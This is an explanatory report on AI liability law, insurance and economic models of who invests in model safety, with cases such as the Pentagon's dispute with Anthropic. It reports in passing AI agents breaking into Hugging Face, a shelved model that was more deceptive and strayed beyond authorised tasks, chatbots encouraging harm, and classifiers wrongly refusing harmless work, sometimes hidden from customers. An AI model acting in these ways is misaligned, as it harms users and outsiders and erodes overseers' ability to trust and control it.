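The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new ones in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models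 can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Hugging Face could not claim under the Product Liability Directive because it is a company.

Harm during testing could be another gap, because a manufacturer isn't liable under the Directive if it proves that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm before a commercial launch. One Green member wants a new liability law to cover testing and development.

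### Rulings and allegations in North America

The best-known early ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip, although the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal didn't consider whether a chatbot supplier should share the cost.

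Some American states have since ruled out similar arguments. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. Utah adopted a narrower rule in 2024 for violations of its consumer protection laws. In California, a provider and a builder can still dispute what caused the harm or blame each other, so the law doesn't settle how they share liability.

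American courts have reached different results in claims against AI developers. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host who hadn't used ChatGPT himself sued after it invented an accusation that he had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because he couldn't show negligence and OpenAI had warned users about errors.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot app for her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims over the app's design go ahead. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component, a role close to that of a model provider. The ruling did not decide whether either company was at fault. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

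The claims in the largest cases against OpenAI are still unproven. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading" protections for different age groups and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms.

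The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. A subpoena is a demand for information and doesn't mean either company broke the law.

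Banks are trying to place some losses on end users. JPMorgan warned on October 13 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the losses it causes, according to ActuIA. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports similar warnings from two other large banks. JPMorgan also blocks outside agents from its customers' accounts (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026).

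The cheapest-preventer principle only partly supports the banks' warnings. A customer can easily avoid sharing a password, but once she has shared it, the agent's maker is better placed to prevent a mistaken transfer. US law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, but generally gives less protection to someone who willingly handed over access. A court might not always accept the banks' position.

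### When refusing can create liability

A provider's standard terms leave a builder little chance of winning damages for a wrongful refusal. Consumers in the EU have stronger rights under the Digital Content Directive (2019). A company that changes an ongoing digital service needs a valid reason set out in the contract and has to inform the consumer. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the consumer can usually cancel without charge within 30 days.

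A student might be able to cancel her chat subscription on these grounds if a classifier change made it useless for her chemistry course. The five-person firm couldn't, because it is a business. The student would mainly be released from the contract, not paid for the work she lost.

Discrimination law could apply if refusals fall more heavily on some groups. Suppose a classifier blocked harmless questions in Arabic three times as often as the same questions in English. EU law on racial equality covers access to services and can prohibit a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. The provider could defend the rule by showing it was a proportionate way to prevent harm, but would need evidence that the Arabic questions carried more risk. Under the main US federal law against race discrimination in contracts, a customer has to prove intent, which is much harder when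 the difference comes from training data.

A provider runs a more direct risk of a deception claim when it hides a refusal, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable 5's limits on AI development work. A regulator could have argued that customers who paid for Anthropic's best model would have wanted to know about the limits. Anthropic could have answered that its system card disclosed the practice, though few customers read such a long document. No court ruled on the question. Visible fallbacks, which Anthropic now uses, carry much less of this risk.

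The AI Act's transparency rules offer limited help here. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), they have applied since August 2026 and require companies to disclose that people are interacting with AI. A customer would not learn from this disclosure that a weaker model has taken over.

A refusal can also contribute to an injury. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts assessing a product designed to prevent damage must consider whether it failed to do so. If an app meant to warn patients about dangerous drug combinations fails to warn them because a classifier blocked the question, the app might be defective. In the United States, people generally have no duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who starts to help and then stops can be liable if this leaves the person worse off. A court could extend that reasoning to an AI agent that abandons a task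 halfway, most plausibly when someone gets hurt.

#### Does the law punish harmful help more?

A provider generally faces a legal penalty for injuries only when it blocks too little, but this is much less true of financial losses.

| Loss | After harmful help | After a wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | Product liability or negligence claims | Possible in special cases, such as a safety product that fails |
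| Stolen or lost money | Outside the EU Directive, and often hard to recover in the US without a contract | Usually excluded by contract |
| A worse service than the company described | Consumer protection law, if the company misrepresented its safety | Consumer protection law, if the company hid the restriction |

American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence and product liability cases. A bank that has to replace thousands of stolen cards may therefore struggle to recover its costs from a provider, almost as much as a builder that lost a $50,000 job to a false positive. This gives the provider a stronger legal reason to prevent physical harms, such as suicides and poisonings, than to prevent fraud.

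Public enforcement is more one-sided. The reported allegations by the attorneys general all concern a chatbot that protected people too little. Regulators can more easily persuade a jury with a case about a teenager's death than with one about a security engineer who lost an afternoon to a wrongful refusal. They also have good reason to put deaths first, but as a result providers rarely have to explain a wrongful refusal to anyone in authority.

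### What insurance covers

Insurance would pay victims when a small builder can't, and it could give the builder a reason to take precautions. In the earlier example, a fair premium for the five-person firm would be $20,000 a year, before the insurer's costs and profit. If identity checks halved the risk, the premium should fall by $10,000. The firm would then spend $2,000 on the checks, which it wouldn't have done without insurance.

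This works only if the insurer can confirm that the checks exist and estimate how much they help. The firm would also spend 11% of its $180,000 annual revenue on the premium, so many firms like it would go without cover unless a customer or a law required it.

Ordinary business insurance may not cover a builder's AI liability. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for other types of policy. When a builder renews its insurance, the new policy may therefore exclude claims involving its main product.

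The new EU rules add risks that older insurance policies didn't anticipate. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for German insurance brokers, warns that the new law may leave businesses with gaps in their cover and urges brokers to review existing policies. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover lost data and psychological injury.

Specialist insurers have started to offer policies for AI. In 2025, the Canadian start-up Armilla launched cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by underperforming AI tools. Armilla first assesses how well the customer's system works. If a chatbot gave correct information 95% of the time at the start and later only 85%, the policy could pay for resulting claims. Cover depends on performance falling below an agreed standard, so a single wrong answer may not be enough.

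Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard called AIUC-1, which requires independent tests for problems such as harmful output, data leaks and unsafe actions. This is the clearest sign that insurers may demand stricter safeguards. But specialist insurers rarely publish their prices, so outsiders can't tell how much a builder saves by adding a particular safeguard.

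A liability insurer pays when an agent harms someone and usually pays nothing when the agent refuses harmless work, so it has a reason to prefer caution. An insurer that guarantees an agent's performance could also lose money on refusals if the policy counts them as failures, so it may not want the strictest possible model. The policy's definition of failure could therefore affect which safeguards the insurer asks for.

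Unlike small builders, large providers can pay ordinary claims, but they may be unable to insure against the largest ones. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 150 judgments of $2 million each.

Insurers depend on losses being mostly independent, so that premiums from many customers pay for the few who have an accident. Losses from agents that share the same few models are not independent, because one jailbreak could lead to thousands of claims in the same week. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. The European Union's Directive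 doesn't require companies to buy insurance, but the Commission has to report by December 2030 on whether they can get it.

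## What economic models say about who invests in safety

Liability and insurance give companies reasons to prevent harm, but a company's spending on safety also depends on how much of the benefit it can keep. Researchers have studied this with game-theoretic models, in which each company does whatever earns it the most, given how the others will respond. These models can show when companies are likely to spend too little, but not how much Anthropic or a five-person firm spends.

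### Tsoy's model

In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing platform builders, such as travel agencies that run customer service chatbots. The chatbots save the agencies money, but a chatbot may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or leads to a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by training the model on more safety data.

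The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much further training to do with its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell and compete for customers.

The cost of producing one unit of an agency's service is:

c = a + b/n^β

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b/n^β is the extra cost of accidents. The amount of safety training is n, and β sets how quickly accidents fall as n grows. If β is 1, doubling n halves the accident cost. (This b has nothing to do with the b in the blocking threshold formula.)

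The total, n, combines both companies' examples. An agency's own examples count in full, because they fit its business. The provider's examples are more general, so the model raises their number to a power between 0 and 1 before adding it. If the power is one half, 100 of the provider's examples count as much as 10 of the agency's own. But the provider's training helps every agency at once, rather than only the agency that does the training.

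Accidents cost the provider nothing directly, but it still has a reason to prevent them because the agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model. Each agency and the provider split the gain from using the model according to their bargaining power.

### An example with four agencies

Suppose four agencies sell fairly similar trips. Each safety example costs an agency $1 and the provider 10 cents. Accidents reduce an agency's profit by $30,000/n. The provider charges a subscription and has the same bargaining power as each agency. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from Tsoy's formulas.

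When an agency has trained its chatbot on 100 examples, one more costs $1 and raises the agency's profit, before that cost, by about $3. About $2 of this comes from rivals, because an agency with lower costs takes some of their customers. The industry as a whole gains only $1, which just covers the cost of the example, so industry profit is highest at 100 examples per agency. But each agency ignores its rivals' losses and keeps adding examples until another would earn it only $1, which happens at 173.

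Competition therefore makes builders invest more than is best for the industry. But customers benefit when agencies' costs fall, so builders don't necessarily invest far too much. The best level is 164 if customers' gains are counted too.

The provider has the opposite problem. It stops at 100 examples, which are worth 10 to each agency. One more would save each agency about 5 cents on its own training, or about 20 cents across all four. The provider would recover half of that through higher fees, just enough to cover the cost of the extra example.

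If the provider went on to 400 examples, it would spend another $30 and save the agencies $40. Its fees would rise by only $20, so it would lose $10 even though the group as a whole would gain $10. The agencies could afford to pay it for the extra work, but they bargain separately, after the provider has finished its training.

With four agencies, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the chatbots less safe, because the agencies make up the difference. The result changes if 32 agencies share the same market:

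| Safety examples | 4 agencies | 32 agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's examples | 100 | about 6,000 |
| What these are worth to each agency | 10 | 78 |
| Each agency's own examples | 163 | 0 |
| Total for each chatbot | 173 | 78 |
| Best total for industry profit | 100 | 35 |
| Best total if customers' gains count | 164 | 84 |

The provider now does all the training, because it can charge 32 agencies for the same work. But each agency has a smaller business and gains less from preventing accidents, so the total amount of training is lower. It is also less than would be best for companies and customers together, and no agency finds it worthwhile to add more.

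The type of fee also affects how much a provider invests in safety. A fee per token raises the cost of each sale, so an agency that pays it loses customers as well as money. In the example with four agencies, each $1 the provider collects this way reduces an agency's profit by about $1.36. The provider can therefore recover less of the value of its training, so it stops at about 54 examples instead of 100. Charging by the token, as Anthropic does for its API, may weaken a provider's incentive to invest in safety.

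### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A government might respond by setting a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a rule can reduce safety if it applies only to the builder.

In their simplest model, a provider brings a product to a certain level of safety and one builder then improves it. The two share revenue, which rises with the final level. Each company's costs rise with the square of its own contribution, so a large improvement is disproportionately expensive. If they split revenue equally, a minimum of 0.49 has this effect:

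| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's contribution | 0.25 | 0 |
| Builder's contribution | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Provider's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 |
| Builder's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 |

Without the rule, the builder adds 0.25 to safety whatever the provider does. If the provider did nothing, final safety would fall to 0.25 and the provider would lose half its revenue. Under the rule, the builder has to reach 0.49 by itself, so the provider can stop working on safety and still collect almost the same revenue, while the builder barely breaks even.

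A lower minimum can do more damage. With an equal split of revenue, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so a rule requiring 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule backfires. When the companies in their model can renegotiate the split under the 0.49 rule, the provider takes about 88% of the revenue and the builder makes no profit.

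A rule for both companies can work much better. If it requires a safety level of 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the final product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could agree to these levels without a rule, but the builder would then earn more by cutting back once the provider had done its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

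Tsoy finds no such backfiring, because the builders in that model aim for a total level of safety instead of adding a fixed amount. In the travel example, each agency brings its chatbot to 173 whether the provider supplies 10 or 20 of that. A required minimum of 150 changes nothing, since the agencies already exceed it, but a minimum of 200 makes the chatbots safer. A rule requiring the provider to train on 400 examples leaves the total at 173 but saves the group $10. Very strict rules can still do damage, because agencies may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

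Which model is more realistic probably depends on the builder. A bank with its own safety team may work towards a fixed standard and do more if the provider does less. A five-person firm that can spare one programmer for a week may do about the same amount whatever the provider does, which is closer to the model of Laufer and colleagues. A weak rule aimed only at small builders is therefore the riskiest choice.

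### Safety demands and new competitors

*Safety versus performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) concludes that strict safety demands help newcomers compete when they fall mainly on established companies. Such demands might otherwise be expected to protect established providers, because newcomers would struggle to meet them.

In one economic model, a company chooses how much of its training data to label with the most useful answers and how much with the safest ones. The safe answers make its AI model somewhat less useful. An established company has to use more of them because it faces more scrutiny from regulators and the public, so its AI model falls short of the best possible performance even with unlimited data. A newcomer under weaker demands only has to beat that reduced performance, which it can do with a limited amount of data.

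The size of this advantage depends on how much data the established company has. When it has little data, the newcomer needs about the same amount. In a middle range, if the established company's data grows 16-fold, the newcomer's needs to grow only 8-fold. Beyond that range, the newcomer needs no additional data, however much the established company adds. These figures use a published estimate of how quickly language models improve with data.

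The newcomer's advantage shrinks as the safety demands on the two companies become more alike. Suppose the established company has unlimited data, and safety reduces its performance slightly more than the newcomer's. Halving that difference multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8, or by about 15 if the difference is even smaller to begin with. Equal standards can therefore be a serious barrier to entry. But Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that unequal standards may lead to a "race to the bottom for safety". Builders would gain a provider that refuses fewer requests, but outsiders would face more risk.

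The model makes several simplifications that could change the result. It assumes that customers all want the same kind of answers and choose the best performer, and that companies don't compete on price. It omits fixed compliance costs, such as audits and legal staff, which are a greater burden for small companies. It also uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, in place of a language model, and Jagadeesan and colleagues have not yet checked whether real models trade safety for performance in the same way.

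### How far Tsoy's assumptions hold

Tsoy assumes that builders can do their own safety training. A travel agency may be able to adapt a chatbot with its own data, but the five-person firm can't retrain the classifiers that Anthropic runs. If the four agencies in the example couldn't train at all, the provider would increase its training from 100 examples to about 4,500. Even so, each chatbot's total would fall from 173 to 67, below the level of 81 that would be best for companies and customers. Underinvestment by a provider therefore does more damage when builders can't make up for it.

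Tsoy first assumes that builders bear all accident costs, then makes the provider liable for some of them in an extension. If this only moves existing costs from builders to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and neither investment nor profits change. Liability that adds new costs makes preventing accidents more valuable, but it also makes the business less profitable, which reduces investment. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the added costs.

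This extension requires the provider and each builder to negotiate both the fee and the builder's safety training. Most small builders accept standard terms and a published price instead. They also can't cover a $2 million judgment, so moving liability to a richer company may matter more in practice than in the model.

Harm that no company pays for can reverse the finding that builders invest too much. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out such harm, but another extension adds uncompensated harm to consumers. If, in the example with four agencies, this harm is as large as the agencies' own accident costs and falls as quickly with training, the best total rises from 164 to 221, above the 173 that the agencies choose. Harm to outsiders would have a similar effect.

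But if training can't prevent most of the harm, the best level of investment in training may be lower than it would be without this harm. Safety training lowers the agencies' costs, so they sell more, and more sales lead to more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

Tsoy's economic model leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer as training data grows. We therefore can't use it to work out how much a provider should spend to keep its AI from helping someone make a biological weapon. A single failure of that kind could cost far more than any builder owns, and years without one would reveal little about the danger.

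As long as builders find it hard to switch providers, adding competing providers lowers fees but doesn't change safety investment. A rival's offer improves a builder's bargaining position, but one more safety example is still worth the same to the builder.

### What a model of wrongful refusals would need

Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful. The builder has already chosen the balance between safety and usefulness that minimizes its costs, and more data only brings the model closer to that balance. This fairly describes building a better classifier, as Anthropic did for its August update to the biology safeguards. But Anthropic's earlier decision to block almost all biology questions was a choice of threshold, which Tsoy's formula has no term for.

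To include both decisions, the formula would have to separate the two kinds of error:

cost = a + (wrongful refusals × loss from each) + (missed harms × loss from each)

Better training would reduce both kinds of error, while a stricter threshold would reduce one and increase the other. The provider would choose the training and the threshold together, and might use a strict threshold as a cheap substitute for training, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5.

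The economic model would also have to specify who bears each loss. In Tsoy's version, builders pay for accidents and pass some of the cost to the provider through lower fees. Wrongful refusals could also lower fees, because builders will pay less for an AI model that often refuses harmless work. Missed harms to outsiders would usually not affect fees.

Builders would have to differ from one another, but Tsoy mostly treats them as identical. Out of ten builders, a stricter threshold might cost one, a security firm, $1,000 and the other nine nothing. The average loss would be $100, but no builder would lose that amount. The security firm may leave, and the other nine have no reason to help it bargain for a more lenient threshold.

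The order of moves would also change. In Tsoy's model, the provider finishes safety training before the fees are set, so builders know what they are buying. In practice, a provider can tighten a classifier after a builder has signed up and adapted its product to the model. The builder can't easily leave by then, so the provider loses less revenue than if builders had known about the change in advance.

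Finally, the economic model would have to include only the harm that a refusal prevents, because builders and attackers can take a refused request to an open-weight model.

The other two models contain some of these elements. Jagadeesan and colleagues let safety reduce performance, but they model the loss as a general decline in quality, not as blocked requests of particular kinds. In one version of Laufer and colleagues' model, companies invest in both safety and performance. When they varied how strongly work on one raised the cost of the other and set a minimum only for the builder, the provider consistently worked on performance alone and left safety to the builder.

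## What pushes safeguards looser or tighter

A provider that announces it blocks fewer requests may have loosened its blocking threshold, which also lets more harmful requests through. It may instead have built a more accurate classifier or relaxed the rules only for some customers.

Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones. With these invented numbers, each change cuts the total number of blocks roughly in half:

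| Change | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9 of 10 | Nobody |
| Looser threshold | 250 | 7 of 10 | Honest customers and criminals |
| More accurate classifier | 250 | 9 of 10 | Honest customers |
| Looser rules for vetted customers | 250 | 9 of 10 | Vetted customers only |

As long as the vetting works, only the looser threshold leaves outsiders worse off. Whether a given pressure harms them therefore depends on which of these changes it tends to produce.

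### Customers who leave

Kireyev's study of chat logs found that refusals often end a conversation, but it did not show where the users went. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) looked at competition between models, using data from LMArena, a website that shows people two models' answers to the same prompt and asks which is better.

From these choices they estimated a discrete choice model, a statistical method for measuring how much each feature of an option affects people's decisions. Theirs covers whether to write a safe or a risky prompt, and which AI model gives the best answer when either might refuse. They then used it to estimate how moderation policies change market shares.

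Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares but refused more often, so weaker open-source models could compete for the risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could make the market more concentrated in favour of the proprietary ones.

A uniform refusal rule, whether strict or lenient, removes the advantage an open model gains by refusing less often than a proprietary one. Suppose an answer from the proprietary model is worth 10 points to a user, an answer from the open model is worth 7, and a refusal is worth nothing. If the proprietary model refuses 40% of risky prompts and the open model refuses none, the proprietary model averages 6 points on those prompts, so users choose the open one. If both refuse 40%, the proprietary model scores higher, by 6 to 4.2. If neither refuses, it scores higher by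 10 to 7.

A regulator may therefore have to choose between a safer market and a more competitive one. But the study estimates market shares from the preferences of LMArena users, not from sales records. These users compare single answers, don't pay for them, and don't have to rebuild a product when they prefer a different model. The study also predates the Fable models and their wide safety margins.

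There is little public evidence from 2026 that platform builders have changed providers because of refusals. One clear case is the product engineer who turned to GLM 5.3 when Claude wouldn't help with a repair. Spending figures show that business customers do change providers. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), Anthropic had 40% of the business market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These estimates come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Two years earlier OpenAI had held half the market, and *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) attributes the change partly to the rise of coding agents.

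Anthropic gained these customers even though its model refused the most requests in Campbell and colleagues' tests of security work. Customers will apparently tolerate refusals from a model that is good enough at everything else. But the figures predate Fable 5, so they don't measure how many customers its stricter safeguards drove away.

Software that switches between models makes it easier for builders to leave a provider, but it can also weaken the pressure on the provider to loosen its safeguards. Suppose a builder spends $100,000 a year on Claude and 2% of its requests are refused. Anthropic loses $100,000 a year if the builder leaves, but only about $2,000 if the builder sends just the refused requests to another company. If the builder uses Anthropic's own fallback for those requests, Anthropic keeps most of the $2,000.

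Pressure from customers has probably contributed to Fable 5's more accurate biology classifier, Opus 5's looser rule on searching source code, and trusted access for penetration testers. These testers lose a great deal from refusals, but there are few of them, so vetting them costs the provider less than changing the rules for everyone.

### Rivals with weaker safeguards

A provider has good reason to block less when a competitor's model would give the same help. In the earlier example, a wrongful refusal cost $5 and a missed harm $10,000, so the joint threshold was about 0.05%. If criminals could get the same answer elsewhere four times out of five, a refusal would prevent only $2,000 of harm on average, and the threshold would rise to about 0.25%.

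Anthropic treats searches for weaknesses as low-risk when other tools can already find those weaknesses. Refusing help that is available elsewhere prevents less harm, so a rival's model can lead a provider to loosen its threshold even if the provider cares only about preventing harm. But a provider that only fears losing sales could make the same argument, and outsiders can't easily check how much help a rival's model gives.

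Open-weight models put the most pressure on providers, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's classifiers. Yet in October 2026, amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had made its latest open-weight model less useful for attacks (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

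Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of this decision frank and unusual for a product launch. Most of the announcement listed benchmark gains, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises "major advances in coding". Moonshot cut the model's hacking ability while improving its coding, a closely related skill, which may help explain why so much of the hacking ability remained.

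A provider can relax a threshold for a hospital or a security firm. If it instead removes training data so that the model never learns a technique, the model can't provide instructions for that technique to anyone, including defenders. Removing data may still be the better method for an open-weight developer, because users can remove a separate classifier in minutes. Someone with enough money and data could train the missing skills back in, but most criminals would find that much harder than removing a classifier.

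The bicycle shop's owner might find Kimi slightly worse at checking her refund form. Moonshot accepted a lower score even though AI companies advertise high ones, and the model remained competitive. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index on December 3, a month after Moonshot published the weights. If other open-weight developers followed Moonshot's example, refusals by Anthropic and OpenAI would prevent more harm, and stricter thresholds would be easier to justify.

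### A large buyer that wants fewer limits

The US Department of Defense has far more power over a provider than a five-person firm does, and Anthropic was already giving it special terms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

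In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons on its own and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and that the department would not give any supplier a veto.

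On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March, he formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
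| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on the military's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and exclude it from defence work |

The two courts disagreed about the risk Anthropic posed to the Pentagon. The San Francisco court found that Anthropic cannot change, shut down or observe a model once the military has installed it, and concluded that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism. The Washington majority was more concerned with what Anthropic might do before installation. It said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal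 court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It was also concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to reconsider the ruling (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (summarised in Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably hear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed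 rulings for the government.

#### What the dispute cost contractors

The appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade associations told the court that the harm extended to their members, who had faced terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and disrupted work. The associations said some members had to consider rebuilding the products they sold to the government, and that members had spent weeks trying to work out the rules from social media posts and shifting official statements.

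According to the San Francisco court's order, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner, which paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Contractors still can't be sure how far the restriction reaches. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government assured contractors they could use Claude as a tool for writing software they sell to the Pentagon. But that assurance concerned the Section 3252 designation, which the San Francisco court later struck down. TechNet argues that the restriction under the surviving designation covers anything a contractor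 uses to perform the affected contract. A cautious contractor may therefore replace Claude even where the government would have allowed it.

The contractors had no part in setting Anthropic's limits or in the government's response. Trade associations and Anthropic both had an interest in describing the damage as severe, and neither gave a total for the contractors' losses. The partner that changed models is still a concrete case of a builder switching because of a dispute over safeguards, although a government order, not a refusal, caused the switch.

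#### Special rules for the buyer

Pressure from the Pentagon mainly produced different rules for one customer, and it didn't change how Claude treated the bicycle shop. The two remaining restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. A safeguard in Claude Gov scores requests for risk, but it can't block them, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. A small laboratory with the same problem would have had to wait for a better classifier or apply for access.

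Even the largest buyer doesn't always get what it wants. Anthropic kept its last two restrictions, at great expense. But Hegseth has instructed the military to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, so every provider that wants this business now faces the same demand. The US government can also push for tighter safeguards, as it did in June with its export controls on Fable 5.

### Reputation and internal standards

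A company may also hold back a model that fails to meet the company's own standards. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

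A stricter classifier would not have solved this problem, because classifiers are designed mainly to catch people who ask for something harmful, and a model that exceeds its authority can do damage even when the request is innocent. The bicycle shop's owner might ask an agent to pay one refund and find that it had paid ten. Anthropic's main concern with Fable 5 was misuse, so it could release the model with a wide safety margin. OpenAI had less to gain from blocking more requests because its concern was the model's own behaviour.

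OpenAI gave up sales, and builders that had planned to use the model had to wait. The delay protected the builders' customers from an agent that might not have followed instructions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI confirmed that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

The decision is good evidence that an internal standard can stop a product, but weaker evidence of why OpenAI stopped this one. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as a failure. It may also have expected news of a deceptive model to hurt it more than a short delay would. The delay turned out to be short, as the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

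Concern for reputation can also make a provider less strict, as it did after the public complaints about Fable 5's blocks. Companies probably respond most to mistakes the public can see. The press is more likely to cover a deceptive agent or a refusal to discuss protein than a builder losing a customer. Lawsuits and insurers mostly push companies to be more cautious.

### Providers that compete with their customers

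Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell coding agents as well as the models that other companies use to build their own. If the five-person firm's agent became popular, its model provider would earn more in fees but might lose customers for its own agent. The provider could then gain from refusing the firm's requests, even harmless ones.

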